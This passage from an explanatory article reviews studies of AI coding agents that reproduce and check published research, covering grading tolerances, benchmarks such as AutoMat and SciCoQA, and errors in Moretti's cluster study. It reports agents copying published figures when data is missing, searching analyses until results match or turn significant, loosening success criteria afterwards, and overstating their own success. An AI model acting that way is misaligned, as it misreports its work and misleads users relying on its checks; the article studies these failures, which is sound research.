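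Nadgir and colleagues made two changes to fix this. They widened the interval by NumPy's default tolerance, which ignores differences of up to roughly one part in 100,000, and they accepted unrounded versions of rounded answers. The first change alone would not have been enough, because one task's output gives the same score as both 0.4929241 and 0.493, which differ by about 15 parts in 100,000.

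Three identical runs don't prove that a result will always be the same. One question was which line in a chart was highest at a certain point, and all three manual runs gave the same answer. After several agents failed the question without any apparent mistake, the researchers ran the code twice more and found that the answer could change. In another task, the answer depended on whether the script ran in an old version of Python with old libraries or in newer ones, which repeated runs on one computer would never have revealed.

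Grading errors like these lower an agent's score in a benchmark, and in a real check the same grading rule would wrongly flag problems with the paper.

The formula can also be used to test whether a published number falls within an interval calculated from new runs. Nadgir and colleagues did this in their randomised study of people working with and without an agent. If the first result did not match the paper after rounding, the participant or agent ran the code twice more and calculated the interval. Of the 25 sessions with an agent, 15 produced a match after rounding, three more produced an interval that contained the published number, and seven failed.

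However, the agents' prompt mistakenly had them check whether the "reproduction value", rather than the paper's value, fell within the interval. None of three numbers can be more than 1.155 standard deviations from their mean, so a test that allows 4.97 will always pass, and an agent that followed the prompt literally would have accepted any discrepancy. The mistake may not have affected the results, because the human participants had the correct instructions and recorded the final outcomes.

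The definition of a match can matter more than the choice of agent. For the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues compared the agents' coefficients with the published ones in several ways. The table shows the share that matched when the agents had the exact regression specification but not the original code. The coefficients are odds ratios, which describe how the odds of an answer change.

| What has to match | Claude Code | Codex |
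|---|---|---|
| Odds ratio, z-score and significance stars, as printed | under 1% | 39.4% |
| Odds ratio, as printed | 17.2% | 58.1% |
| Direction and statistical significance | over 91% | over 91% |

Codex's 39.4% is also an average of five very different runs. Two matched at least 95.8% of the numbers, and the other three matched almost none. Alizadeh and colleagues think the successful runs may have recovered the original Stata method and its rounding, while the others used a slightly different method in Python.

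### From a number to a claim

A paper can describe a result unfairly even when the number reproduces. Suppose the claim in the breakfast study's abstract is that "free breakfasts substantially raise maths scores", and the agent reproduces the figure of 3.2. Whether 3.2 is substantial depends on how widely scores vary, and using the word "raise" means assuming that the schools serving breakfast were otherwise similar to the rest. If the agent writes "the main finding reproduces", readers may think it has confirmed the whole claim when it has checked only the number.

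A mismatch can also leave the claim intact. If the paper reports 3.214 and the code gives 3.217, the third decimal place is wrong but the claim about breakfast is unaffected. In the immigration study, one table prints an odds ratio of 1.128 with two stars for statistical significance, but its z-score of 2.458 qualifies for only one under the table's own legend. Every run with the original code therefore disagreed with the paper on one of 72 cells. An agent should report the misprint, but it only makes a p-value of about 0.014 look smaller and doesn't change the estimate.

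In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can use output to judge a claim. Their benchmark, AutoMat, contains 85 claims from ten papers that use simulations or machine learning to study materials. For some claims, the agents had to rebuild the method from the paper, and for others they had the authors' code or data. For a third group, they had the finished output and mainly had to interpret it.

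Another AI agent scored each attempt from 1 to 5, following a step-by-step procedure that experts had written. A score of 4 or 5 counted as success. When experts scored 40 of the attempts, their scores were within one point of the automatic ones 80% of the time. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding on 53% of claims, and Codex with GPT-5.4 did worst, with 23%.

Agents given the finished output succeeded 36% to 45% of the time, compared with 37% to 71% when they had code or data and had to do the work themselves. The groups contain different claims, so this doesn't show that interpreting output is harder than producing it. The finished-output group may also be small, since 4 and 5 successes out of 11 would round to 36% and 45%. But the result does show that agents can fail even with no code to repair or simulations to run.

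In one attempt, an agent reproduced a published performance score almost exactly, but it used a different subset of the data than the paper did. The agent had therefore not tested the conclusion that the score was meant to support.

Some agents also reported success despite large numerical errors or failed calculations. The evaluator found this overconfidence in 7% to 21% of attempts, depending on the model and harness. A more structured system, which used a fresh session to assess the results, had nine such cases out of 85, compared with 17 for Claude Code using the same model, Sonnet 4.6. But it had no clear advantage in overall success. The experts also agreed only moderately with the evaluator's labels for particular kinds of failure. The researchers had identified every claim in AutoMat as reproducible, so the test can't measure how often an agent would accept a claim that its output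 contradicts.

### Similar estimates, different conclusions

An agent's conclusion can change even when its estimates barely do. In a new analysis of the immigration data, Alizadeh and colleagues had Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 choose their own methods to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Each agent did the task 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with a prompt telling it to "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". A negative estimate supports the hypothesis.

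| | Estimates that were negative and statistically significant | Runs that concluded the hypothesis was supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral prompt | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, slanted prompt | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral prompt | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, slanted prompt | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

With the slanted prompt, Claude Code went from rarely supporting the hypothesis to nearly always supporting it, although most of its estimates still showed no clear effect. It had many results to choose from, averaging 53 estimates per run even with the neutral prompt. A milder prompt, which only told the agents that they believed the hypothesis, had little effect on their estimates or conclusions.

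Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to Claude Code leaving out rules for what would count as support. With the slanted prompt, 12 of its 20 plans had no such rule, and at least ten of those 12 runs supported the hypothesis. But the totals imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule also supported it, whereas none of the 11 runs with a rule did under the neutral prompt. Including a rule evidently did little to counter the slanted prompt, perhaps because the agent didn't apply the rule. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule that the agent had set in advance.

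This was one dataset and one hypothesis, and few people checking a paper would give such a blatant instruction. But agents can disagree even without that instruction. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that two AI agents could reach different conclusions about the same task from the same data, although it tested only one task and the models couldn't revise their code after seeing an error. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) warns that when defensible analyses take little effort to produce, people can easily report only the ones they like. The same problem can arise when someone asks an agent for a verdict several times and keeps only one.

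Agents may also exaggerate how well their own work went. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The best attempts achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and the models' write-ups overstated how close they had come. Inventing a method is much harder than checking a table, so the rate of exaggeration may not carry over, but in both cases the agent writes the account of its own work.

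## What happens when the assistant knows the expected answer

Someone who asks an agent to check a paper usually supplies the paper, so the agent knows the expected number before it runs anything. In the school breakfast study, that number is 3.2. If the agent can't produce a result of its own, it may copy 3.2 from the paper. If it gets a different result, such as 2.6, it may keep changing the analysis until it gets 3.2. In both cases, the agent reports a match that it did not get from the paper's data and code.

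*Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes an analyst who lacks the skill to find the truth from one who lets something other than the evidence shape the conclusion. The tests described so far mostly measure skill. An agent could do well on them and still lean towards an answer it has already seen.

### Copying a result that the data can't produce

Alizadeh and colleagues normally withheld the paper in their test of 54 social science packages. They repeated the test twice, once with the paper included and once with both the paper and a prompt that favoured agreement with it. Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because the data they needed was missing, so the right answer was "No Data".

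| | Code and data only | With the paper | With the paper and the slanted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, all tasks | 93.4% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| Claude Code, impossible tasks | 100% | 63.3% | 70.0% |
| Codex, all tasks | 62.1% | 65.4% | 74.1% |
| Codex, impossible tasks | 100% or 90% | 90.0% | 60.0% |

One of the impossible tasks comes from a study of people who cheat on surveys. The study used a German sample and an American one, but the package contains only the German data. The agent has to report what share of the Americans cheated on at least one question, or answer "No Data" if the data is missing. An agent that has only the package can't calculate the share. If it also has the paper, it can report the published figure instead of answering "No Data", and Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents tended to do this on such tasks.

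This doesn't show in the overall scores because 211 of the tasks were possible. On those tasks, having the paper raised Claude Code's accuracy from about 93% to 96%. Some of that gain is probably legitimate, since a paper can help an agent find the right file or regression. But for each of them the right answer was also the published result, so an agent could have scored a point by copying it, and the scores don't show how much of the gain came from copying.

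The same problem affects Codex's improvement. Codex gave no answer to 17.8% of tasks without the paper, 12.2% with it, and 0.5% when the slanted prompt was added. Alizadeh and colleagues suggest that the paper helped Codex understand the files and that the prompt made it persist through errors. That is plausible, but an agent that filled gaps from the paper would also leave fewer tasks unanswered. A reader can find out which happened by looking in the log for the command that produced each number.

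Each agent attempted the ten impossible tasks three times, so Claude Code's 63.3% means it got 11 of 30 answers wrong. The three attempts at each task are not independent evidence. If the lower of the two figures for Codex's starting point is correct, the paper did not change Codex's score on these tasks.

Agents may be less likely to copy published results when the code runs properly. A misprint in the immigration study, which gave one entry an extra significance star, provides a small test of this. Alizadeh and colleagues found that even agents with full access to the original materials did not reproduce the extra star. The agents evidently took that entry from their own output and not from the printed table, although this is only one entry in one paper.

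### A request for the closest result

The slanted prompt is written as if by a principal investigator who wants to report uncertainty "as accurately and transparently as possible". It tells the agent to try "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that "most closely align with the analyses reported in the original paper". None of these instructions is obviously dishonest. On some of the impossible tasks, both agents responded with plausible numbers, using values from the paper to fill the gaps.

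Alizadeh and colleagues compare these results with the runs that had no paper. Claude Code's score falls from 100% to 70% in that comparison, but the agents in the slanted runs also had the paper, so the fall can't be attributed to the prompt alone. A fairer comparison is with the runs that had the paper and an ordinary prompt. Claude Code got 19 of 30 answers right in those runs and 21 with the slanted prompt, so the paper alone seems to account for the whole fall, and neutral wording would not have protected the user. Codex fell from 27 right answers with the ordinary prompt to 18 with the slanted one, so the wording probably did matter in its case.

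The pattern was reversed in the immigration study, where a similar prompt changed Claude Code's conclusions in most runs but had little effect on Codex's. That study used newer models and a much more open-ended task, so these results don't show that either agent is generally more independent.

### How a search can pass as a robustness check

Alizadeh and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented case. A package gives a treatment effect of 0.12 with a p-value of 0.08, but the paper reports 0.18 with a p-value of 0.03. The agent should report both sets of numbers and say they differ. An agent looking for agreement might instead change the control variables, drop part of the sample, define the outcome differently or calculate the standard errors another way. When one combination gives 0.18, the agent can report that the published estimate holds under a defensible specification.

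The assistant might not have to search long for a match. A p-value of 0.08 means the estimate of 0.12 is about 1.75 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.07. The gap between 0.12 and the published 0.18 is smaller than that, and a few changes to the sample or the controls could easily move an estimate that far. Suppose the reasonable alternatives give estimates spread evenly between 0.08 and 0.22. Each has about a 1 in 14 chance of rounding to 0.18, so the chance of at least one match is 52% after ten independent attempts and 95% after 40. Real specifications share most of their data, so the chance would rise more slowly, but an agent can run dozens of regressions in the time a person takes to run a few.

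A proper robustness check and a search for agreement both change defensible choices, and they may run identical regressions. The robustness check is meant to show how much the estimate moves, so it reports all the results, including those furthest from the paper's. A search for agreement reports only the closest one, which hides the most important result of the re-run, that the authors' own code gives 0.12. To tell the two apart, a reader needs to know how many specifications the agent ran and what each one gave.

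The system that reanalysed the study of musical dislikes was designed to run a search of this kind. Kubota and colleagues disclosed this and published the scores from the other attempts. An agent that runs such a search without being told to may report only its last attempt.

Reporting every result doesn't guarantee a sensible summary. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, Jessica Hullman (2026) describes asking Claude Code to reproduce one of her own papers and then vary the analysis. It worked quickly but summarised the results as the share of specifications that were statistically significant. Hullman considers that share uninterpretable because the specifications are not a random sample of anything. An agent with five significant and five non-significant results can raise the share from 50% to 75% by adding ten trivial variations on the significant ones.

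### Searching for a significant result

An agent may also know what kind of answer the user wants without having a particular number to aim for. Asher, Malzahn, Persano and colleagues tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?* (2026). P-hacking means trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the agents usually behaved consistently under normal prompts, but that nudges could change their behaviour, especially when the prompt presented trying different specifications as a valid way to explore the data. The slanted prompt in the reproduction test also presents it this way.

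Newer models also search for significance when a prompt encourages it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero, and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single test chosen in advance would be significant in 5% of such datasets. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time, the lowest rate of the four, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 88% of the time. The highest rate was 98%. Running 15 independent tests and reporting the best would give a rate of 54%, and running 41 would give 88%.

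Gunsilius and colleagues measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result by rerunning the agent on many random subsamples of the data. They calculate how often it chooses its original analysis across all the subsamples, and how often it does so in those where that analysis gives a p-value at least as favourable as the original. The second rate divided by the first is the selection multiplier, λ. If the agent ignores the results when choosing, λ is 1.

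Suppose that an agent working on the breakfast data reports an analysis with a p-value of 0.03. It chooses that analysis in 20% of all subsamples, but in 50% of those where the p-value is 0.03 or lower, so λ is 2.5. If breakfast has no effect, the analysis will give a p-value that low in 3% of datasets. Bayes' rule then gives the chance of such a p-value among the datasets where the agent chooses this analysis:

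0.03 × 0.50 ÷ 0.20 = 0.075

The corrected p-value is 0.075, which is above the usual cutoff. In simulations, this correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. The correction requires many extra runs, and it assumes that the agent describes its chosen analysis accurately and doesn't change how it chooses as the dataset grows.

Gunsilius and colleagues also tried the method on real data. Given data from a 1994 study of minimum wages and asked for the most statistically compelling result, GPT-6.1 Sol was almost twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same specification every time. With the immigration data, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to limit its own search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's assurance that it did not search is therefore weak evidence.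 Some agents also adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this did not solve the problem, because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

The agent could choose the analysis in these experiments, but in a computational reproduction the original script already specifies it. An agent that keeps to the script therefore has much less room to search for an analysis that gives the expected answer. The risk of such a search grows when the agent rewrites the code, fills in a missing step or adds robustness checks.

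An agent can also reach the desired answer by relaxing the standard for success. In the immigration study, Alizadeh and colleagues found three slanted runs in which Claude Code did this. In one, it decided after seeing the results that 16 of 18 estimates pointing in the expected direction counted as support. In another, it acknowledged that the conclusion depended on which summary it used, then chose the more lenient one. In the third, it loosened its threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10. An agent checking a paper could similarly get 2.9 instead of 3.2 and only then decide that a difference of 0.3 is close enough.

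Codex's conclusions in that study barely changed, but its estimates may have. With the slanted prompt, the share of its estimates that significantly contradicted the hypothesis fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. An agent steered towards the hypothesis should produce fewer results against it, so Alizadeh and colleagues seem to have it backwards when they take the fall as a sign that the prompt did not steer Codex's choices. The fall could still be due to chance, because the uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap.

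The milder prompt in that study, which only told the agents what they believed, had less effect. The average estimate hardly moved, from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for each agent. Among the human teams that analysed the same data, those with anti-immigration views averaged −0.013 and those with neutral views −0.001. On this evidence, mentioning an expectation does less harm than asking the agent to select results that fit it, though the study covers only one hypothesis.

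### Results the model may remember

Withholding the paper from the assistant may not be enough, because its training data may include the paper. A famous result may also appear in textbooks, lecture notes and news articles. If the assistant has memorized that the answer is 3.2, it can copy or search for that number without the PDF.

Alizadeh and colleagues looked for signs of this by removing identifying details from their packages and asking the agents to name the papers. Claude Code got the title, authors, journal and year all right for six of the 54 papers (11.1%), and Codex did so for none. Claude Code's six successes may not have come from memory, because the agents were also told to search the files for clues, and the researchers could have missed some when they cleaned the packages.

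The agents also did about as well on papers published after their training data ended as on earlier ones. Claude Code scored 93.3% on tasks from earlier papers and 96.2% on tasks from later ones, while Codex scored 62.9% and 62.5%. This is useful evidence that the scores don't come mainly from memory, but going by the publication dates in the article, only eight papers are too recent to be in Claude Code's training data.

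Neither test shows what happens when the agent knows which paper it is checking. The CORE-Bench comparison described earlier comes closer, because both agents' scores fell after the researchers removed the identifying details. Broken packages may explain much of Codex's fall, but not Claude Code's, because Claude Code failed to produce an answer for only 1.2% of the edited tasks. It may have remembered some of the original answers, or the titles and names may have helped it understand the files. If they did, removing them made the tasks harder, and the lower score isn't evidence of memory.

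An assistant can also remember a study without remembering its coefficients. The immigration study is well known among researchers who study how analysts' choices affect results. Yet when the agents had only a description of its methods, they matched about 1% or fewer of its 72 coefficients exactly. If they had memorised the tables, they did not use that memory. The risk of recalling a result is probably greater for a headline figure that many sources repeat than for one row of a regression table.

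Packages are rarely anonymous in real checks. Most users give the agent the paper's title, and the scripts often contain the authors' names. An agent with web access doesn't need to remember the published results because it can look them up, as GPT-5.4 did in the CORE-Bench run with broken data links.

### Prompts that ask for errors

A user who worries about false agreement might tell the agent to find the mistakes in a paper, but this could lead the agent to overstate the paper's faults. If the user asks it to "list the five most serious errors in this package" and it finds only one, it has to either return a short list or fill the other four places with trivial faults, defensible choices described as errors, or false claims.

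There is little evidence on how often this happens when agents check research code. The most relevant result comes from mathematics. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* tested whether models go along with self-contradictory problems, and GPT-5.2 at high effort did so in 36% of cases. Asking for errors in a correct package is similarly flawed, because there are none to find. But solving an impossible maths problem is quite different from reviewing a script, so the 36% can't be used to estimate how many reported errors are invented.

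Other tests don't settle the question because they used neutral prompts or contained no correct work. In *Can AI do replications?*, Wiebe used neutral prompts that asked models whether a method was sound and whether the code implemented it correctly. He also asked only about ten issues he already knew to be problems, so a model that objected to everything would have done well.

Hullman expects the best AI review tools to find many issues that people have missed, and thinks that many or most of these will be real. She bases this prediction on her own use of such a tool, and it doesn't cover what happens when a user insists in the prompt that errors exist.

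Agents can be too critical without any such prompt, even when they know what the paper reports. *REPRO-Bench* gave its agents the full paper and a list of its main findings, but they still made the grading mistakes described earlier, which were unfair to the authors. Those agents were much weaker than current ones.

A direct test would give the same agent a mix of packages, some that experts had found to be correct and some with known errors, under both a neutral prompt and one that demands errors. If the demanding prompt produced more false alarms without finding more real errors, it would only waste the user's time. If it produced more of both, the choice of prompt would depend on how much work it takes to check each report. The user can test an invented error, such as a line of code that supposedly drops the wrong pupils, but has no particular reason to recheck a false match.

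## Finding errors that a successful run does not reveal

If the original code contains a mistake, a re-run repeats it and its numbers still match the published ones, as with the mislabelled school in the breakfast example. An agent can therefore carry out every step correctly, report the comparison honestly and still approve a wrong result.

To find an error in code that runs successfully, an agent has to check whether the code does what it should. It can read the script, inspect the data partway through the run, or compare the code with the paper's description. In tests, the share of known errors that models found ranged from less than half to 99%.

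### Ten problems in one paper

In 2021 the economist Enrico Moretti published a study in the *American Economic Review* on whether inventors produce more patents in larger technology clusters. A cluster is all the inventors in one research field in one city. His main estimate was an elasticity of 0.0676, which means inventors in a cluster twice as large produce about 5% more patents.

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, used the study as its main evidence on technology clusters for its housing policy grants. It hired Michael Wiebe to do a small extension of the study, and he kept finding problems, ten in all, as he describes in *Moretti replication published in AER*. By March 2026 the same journal had accepted his comment on the paper, with Moretti as one of the referees.

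The most serious coding error concerns cause and effect. A local subsidy could attract inventors to a city and also help them patent more, so larger clusters might not cause the extra patents. To rule this out, Moretti used an instrument, something that changes the size of a cluster but doesn't otherwise affect how much its inventors patent. He built it from changes in the number of inventors in the same field employed by firms in other cities.

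The code calculates each change by subtracting the value in the row above. This works only if each city's rows are together and in order of year, but the code does not sort the data by city. The invented numbers below show what can happen when the rows are sorted only by year.

| City | Year | Inventors | Change from the row above | Correct change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2000 | 100 | none | none |
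| B | 2000 | 500 | 400 | none |
| A | 2001 | 110 | −390 | 10 |
| B | 2001 | 520 | 410 | 20 |

The script finishes normally because every subtraction is valid arithmetic, but it compares one city with another instead of with itself a year earlier. When Wiebe corrected the order, the estimate was no longer statistically significant.

A similar error affects Moretti's test of whether successful inventors were moving to larger clusters. The test uses cluster size in the five years before and after each observation. The code finds "last year" by going up one row, but an inventor has a row only for years with a patent. If someone patented in 2001, 2002 and 2005, the code treats the cluster size from 2002 as the size in 2004. When Wiebe used the actual years, the sample shrank and this estimate lost its significance too.

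Other errors changed the paper's secondary findings. Moretti reported that patents from larger clusters receive more citations, using the logarithm of citations per patent. Zero has no logarithm, so the code adds 0.00001 first, which the text does not mention. The logarithm of 0.00001 is about −11.5, while the logarithms of 1 and 100 are 0 and 4.6. Going from no citations to one therefore counts for two and a half times as much as going from one to 100. Wiebe's comment has the same title as Moretti's paper, and its appendix, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, shows how much the choice of constant matters:

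| Constant added | Estimated effect of cluster size on citations |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.117 |
| 0.001 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | −0.003 |
| 1 | −0.023 |

Wiebe prefers Poisson regression, which can handle zeros without adding anything. When he uses it and corrects another error in how the code counts citations, he finds that patents from larger clusters receive significantly fewer citations.

Moretti also reported that the effect of cluster size on patenting was about the same in small and large clusters. His code left out the terms that give each quarter of the size range its own baseline. With those terms included, the elasticity is 0.019 in the smallest quarter and 0.143 in the largest.

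None of these errors would make a re-run disagree with the paper, but two of the other problems might. First, the cleaning code matches inventors to firms ambiguously when a patent lists several of each, and Stata breaks the ties at random. The dataset therefore changes slightly on every run, which Wiebe says is why the paper gives its main estimate as 0.0676, 0.0669 and 0.0662 in different places. But an agent that started from the final dataset would never run the cleaning code, and one that did run it might dismiss a difference in the third decimal place as noise. Second, the published version of one appendix figure lacks a coefficient that the original code produces.

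Wiebe's corrections remove the evidence that the correlation between cluster size and patenting is causal, but they don't show that larger clusters have no effect. Reproducing the published 0.0676 could not have shown whether the evidence for causation was sound.

### Wiebe's test of three tools

Wiebe then tested whether AI tools could find the ten problems. In *Can AI do replications?*, he gave GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 the paper, the README and the code, and asked two questions about each result, one on the method and one on the code. The models could read the code but not run it. He also gave the paper and code, in a single PDF, to refine.ink, an AI service that reviews papers. He graded every answer himself, out of ten.

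| Problem | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | refine.ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier and later years taken from row position | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong model for inventors who move city | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Instrument not sorted by city | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Citations: tiny constant and cancelled adjustment for coauthors | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| No separate baseline for each size quarter | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Gaps in inventors' records filled incorrectly | 7 | 2 | 0 |
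| Mistaken reasoning about years without patents | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong cluster size and no adjustment for coauthors in a quality test | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Adjusting twice for team size | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Merges that change the data on every run | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.8** | **5.9** | **2.3** |

Wiebe's published comment concentrates on the two problems that mattered most. All three tools found the first, the unsorted instrument. None noticed the second, that the model for inventors who move city was unsuitable, although they found smaller faults in it. That model was supposed to show how people's output changes when they move to a larger or smaller cluster, but it doesn't use the change in cluster size that comes from moving.

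Both GPT models also missed the error that cancels the adjustment for coauthors. Moretti's method gives each coauthor an equal share of a patent and its citations. If two people share a patent with ten citations, each has five citations and half a patent. The code divides five by a half and gets ten, the unadjusted number. It should divide by one whole patent and get five. The line with the division looks reasonable, and a reader can see the problem only by going back to the file that defines both variables.

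The two GPT models had nearly the same average, but they often succeeded on different problems. Taking the better score for each problem would give an average of 7.2. Some of this variation is probably chance, since Wiebe says GPT-5.2 had found the missing baselines in earlier attempts. A single review that finds nothing wrong is therefore weaker evidence that there are no errors than the average score suggests.

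The test was in some ways easier than ordinary checking. Wiebe directed the GPT models to each faulty result in turn, while a user wouldn't know where to look. His full prompt for GPT-5.2 was also less neutral than the two main questions, because he told the model not to be "overly nice to the paper" and gave missing years in the data as an example of a fatal flaw. The example hinted at one of the ten problems but partly backfired, because GPT-5.2 found code that fills in missing years for one appendix table and wrongly assumed that this code applied to the main results.

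The models may also have already seen some of the criticism. Wiebe writes that only he knew what the problems were, but *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026), a statistics blog post, says the blog had mentioned his work on the paper a couple of years earlier.

Refine.ink isn't directly comparable because it takes no instructions, so Wiebe couldn't point it to a particular result, and its makers did not design it to evaluate code. Its 2.3 may be closer to what a tool achieves when it has to find the problems unaided.

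Because Wiebe asked only about real problems, the scores don't measure how many false alarms a user would have to sort through. He suggests testing for false alarms with a correct table from the same paper.

### When the paper and code describe different methods

Measuring how often models find errors in general requires more than one paper. In *SCICOQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 635 mismatches between papers and their code. Of these, 92 are real and come from problems users reported on GitHub and from published attempts to reproduce earlier work. GPT-5 created the other 543 by altering code that accompanied real papers.

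A mismatch between the paper and the code could be a difference in method, a step in the paper missing from the code, or an important step in the code that the paper doesn't mention. In one case, the paper describes multiplying a model's internal values by one learned quantity and adding another, but the code first maps both quantities into the range from 0 to 1, which limits what the model can do.

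The researchers gave 22 models each paper and its code and asked for a list of mismatches. They measured recall, the share of mismatches that a model finds. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini did best on the real mismatches, each finding 43 of the 92 (46.7%). Models found it hardest to notice steps that the paper leaves out, probably because code is full of details that no paper needs to mention. They also did worse when the paper and code were longer.

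Confirming a described mismatch between a paper and its code seems much easier than finding one. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 helped confirm the 92 real cases using a description of each, but when Gemini had only the paper and the code, it missed more than half of them.

Baumgärtner and Gurevych also estimated precision, the share of a checker's reported errors that are real. For 20 papers in their own fields, they checked by hand the mismatches that three models had reported and that were missing from the original list. Most were real. Together with the original list, these made 129 mismatches, or more than six per paper.

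| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.6% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5 | 88.0% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.9% | 55.8% |

The recall figures are probably too high, because the combined list couldn't include mismatches that nobody had found. Recall may be low partly because the models stop too early. GPT-5 reported an average of 4.6 mismatches per paper across the whole test, so even if all its reports had been correct, it could not have found every mismatch in a typical paper from this group. A user who receives four accurate criticisms from a model could easily assume there are no others.

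These results cover only some of the errors that can remain after a successful run. Baumgärtner and Gurevych excluded ordinary bugs, which they treat as separate from the method a paper describes. The undisclosed 0.00001 in Moretti's code would probably count as a mismatch, but the unsorted instrument might not. Nearly all the real cases come from computer science, and the models tested are now well behind the best available.

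### Problems that users reported

*ReproRepo* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used newer models and a much larger collection of real problems. The collection covered 1,149 machine learning papers and 7,553 reproducibility problems that people had reported on GitHub. Agents received each paper and its code, without the reports, and listed the problems they expected a user to have. They could inspect the files but not run anything. GPT-5.5 then compared the first ten items on each list with the GitHub reports.

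Codex with GPT-5.5 did best. It found at least one related problem for 89.7% of papers from a 2026 conference. This figure is much higher than the SciCoQA results, but "related" is a loose standard. A finding could count if it concerned a different fault in the same evaluation script. By the stricter standard, which requires the same problem with the same trigger, the agent found at least one problem for 59.7% of papers. It found only 25.4% of all the problems.

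Most of the reports concerned visible problems, such as missing files or commands that didn't match the paper. The agent was best at finding an incorrect setup, followed by code that crashes immediately. It struggled more with code that crashes late and code that finishes but gives a wrong number. Li and colleagues point out that finding these errors often requires running the code or comparing its output with the paper.

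For problems that the original authors had since fixed, Li and colleagues gave the agents the repaired code and counted a false alarm if an agent still reported the old problem. The false alarm rate was at most 3.5%, but this excludes any unrelated faults that the agents might have invented.

A second check gives better evidence on whether the agent invents faults. The researchers looked at 89 papers for which the agent's top finding did not match the one problem a user had reported, and judged that all 89 findings had concrete support in the files. But only three concerned a conflict between the paper's procedure and its code. The rest were about documentation, software, missing files or missing instructions. An agent can therefore give accurate warnings about a package without finding any reason to doubt the published number.

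### From 30% to 99% in eighteen months

*Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) reports a much more favourable result from economics. It measured how well AI checkers find errors in policy evaluations, which are studies of how a tax, subsidy or law affects people. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott needed an automatic checker because their project had used AI to write 1,000 such papers between January and April 2026, far more than they could afford to have experts review.

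The CRED codebook, a list of error types, was written first, and checkers were then tested on whether they could find errors of those types. The main test uses papers with a single known error each. The first reasoning models, about eighteen months earlier, found around 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

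A separate evaluation measured precision by having an expert judge an older model's findings. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott chose GPT-5.5 at high effort, which had the best recall at the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's precision could be higher or lower. A checker can raise its recall simply by reporting more, so the 99% doesn't show how much a user should believe any single report.

Recall also fell when papers contained more than one error, although the researchers had not yet tested every new model on such papers. This makes the 99% harder to apply to real research, where one paper can contain several errors. Moretti's study had ten known problems, and the papers that Baumgärtner and Gurevych examined closely had more than six mismatches each. The checkers' stated confidence was too unreliable for deciding when a person could safely skip the review.

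### Why the scores differ so much

Newer models explain some of the gap between 99% and the lower scores, but probably not all of it. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that the best models of February 2026 had a recall of about 83%. Models from about the same time scored 5.9 out of 10 on Moretti's paper and found 46.7% of the real mismatches in SciCoQA. The kind of error, the number of errors and the scoring rules must account for much of the difference.

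Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. To be confident that a paper contains exactly one error, researchers normally have to plant it in a paper they trust, and it can then contradict the existing text. Suppose someone deleted the separate baselines from the code of a correct version of Moretti's paper. The text would still say that the effect is seven times as large in the biggest clusters, and a model could notice that the code can't have produced that result. In the real paper, the error came first. Moretti saw four similar estimates and wrote that the effect varied little, so the text agrees with the faulty output.

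Natural errors in published papers have survived checks by the authors, their colleagues and the journal's referees, who will have caught many of the obvious ones. Someone who plants errors from a list of known types may produce a larger share of obvious ones. The list also limits the test, because a checker doesn't lose points for missing an error that isn't on it. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledge that their codebook doesn't cover everything that can go wrong.

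SciCoQA tested the same models on planted and real mismatches. GPT-5 found 70.0% of the planted mismatches but no more than 46.7% of the real ones. It had an unusual advantage on the planted ones because it had written them, and the planted set also included more papers from outside computer science, which tend to have less code. Still, the 22 models' scores on the two kinds were strongly correlated (0.94). Planted errors therefore seem useful for ranking models but unreliable for predicting what share of real errors a model will find.

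The choice of model greatly affects how many errors are found, even when all of them are planted. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, summarises a November 2026 benchmark in which researchers put 357 errors into real papers on astrophysics and machine learning. Detection rates differed by 50 percentage points depending on the model, so a high score for one checker is little evidence that another will do well.

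A fair test of the newest models would use natural errors that experts had confirmed but not yet made public. Wiebe's ten problems would have been suitable before he published them, but they are much less useful now because a future model may have been trained on his explanation.

### Reviewers that ran the code

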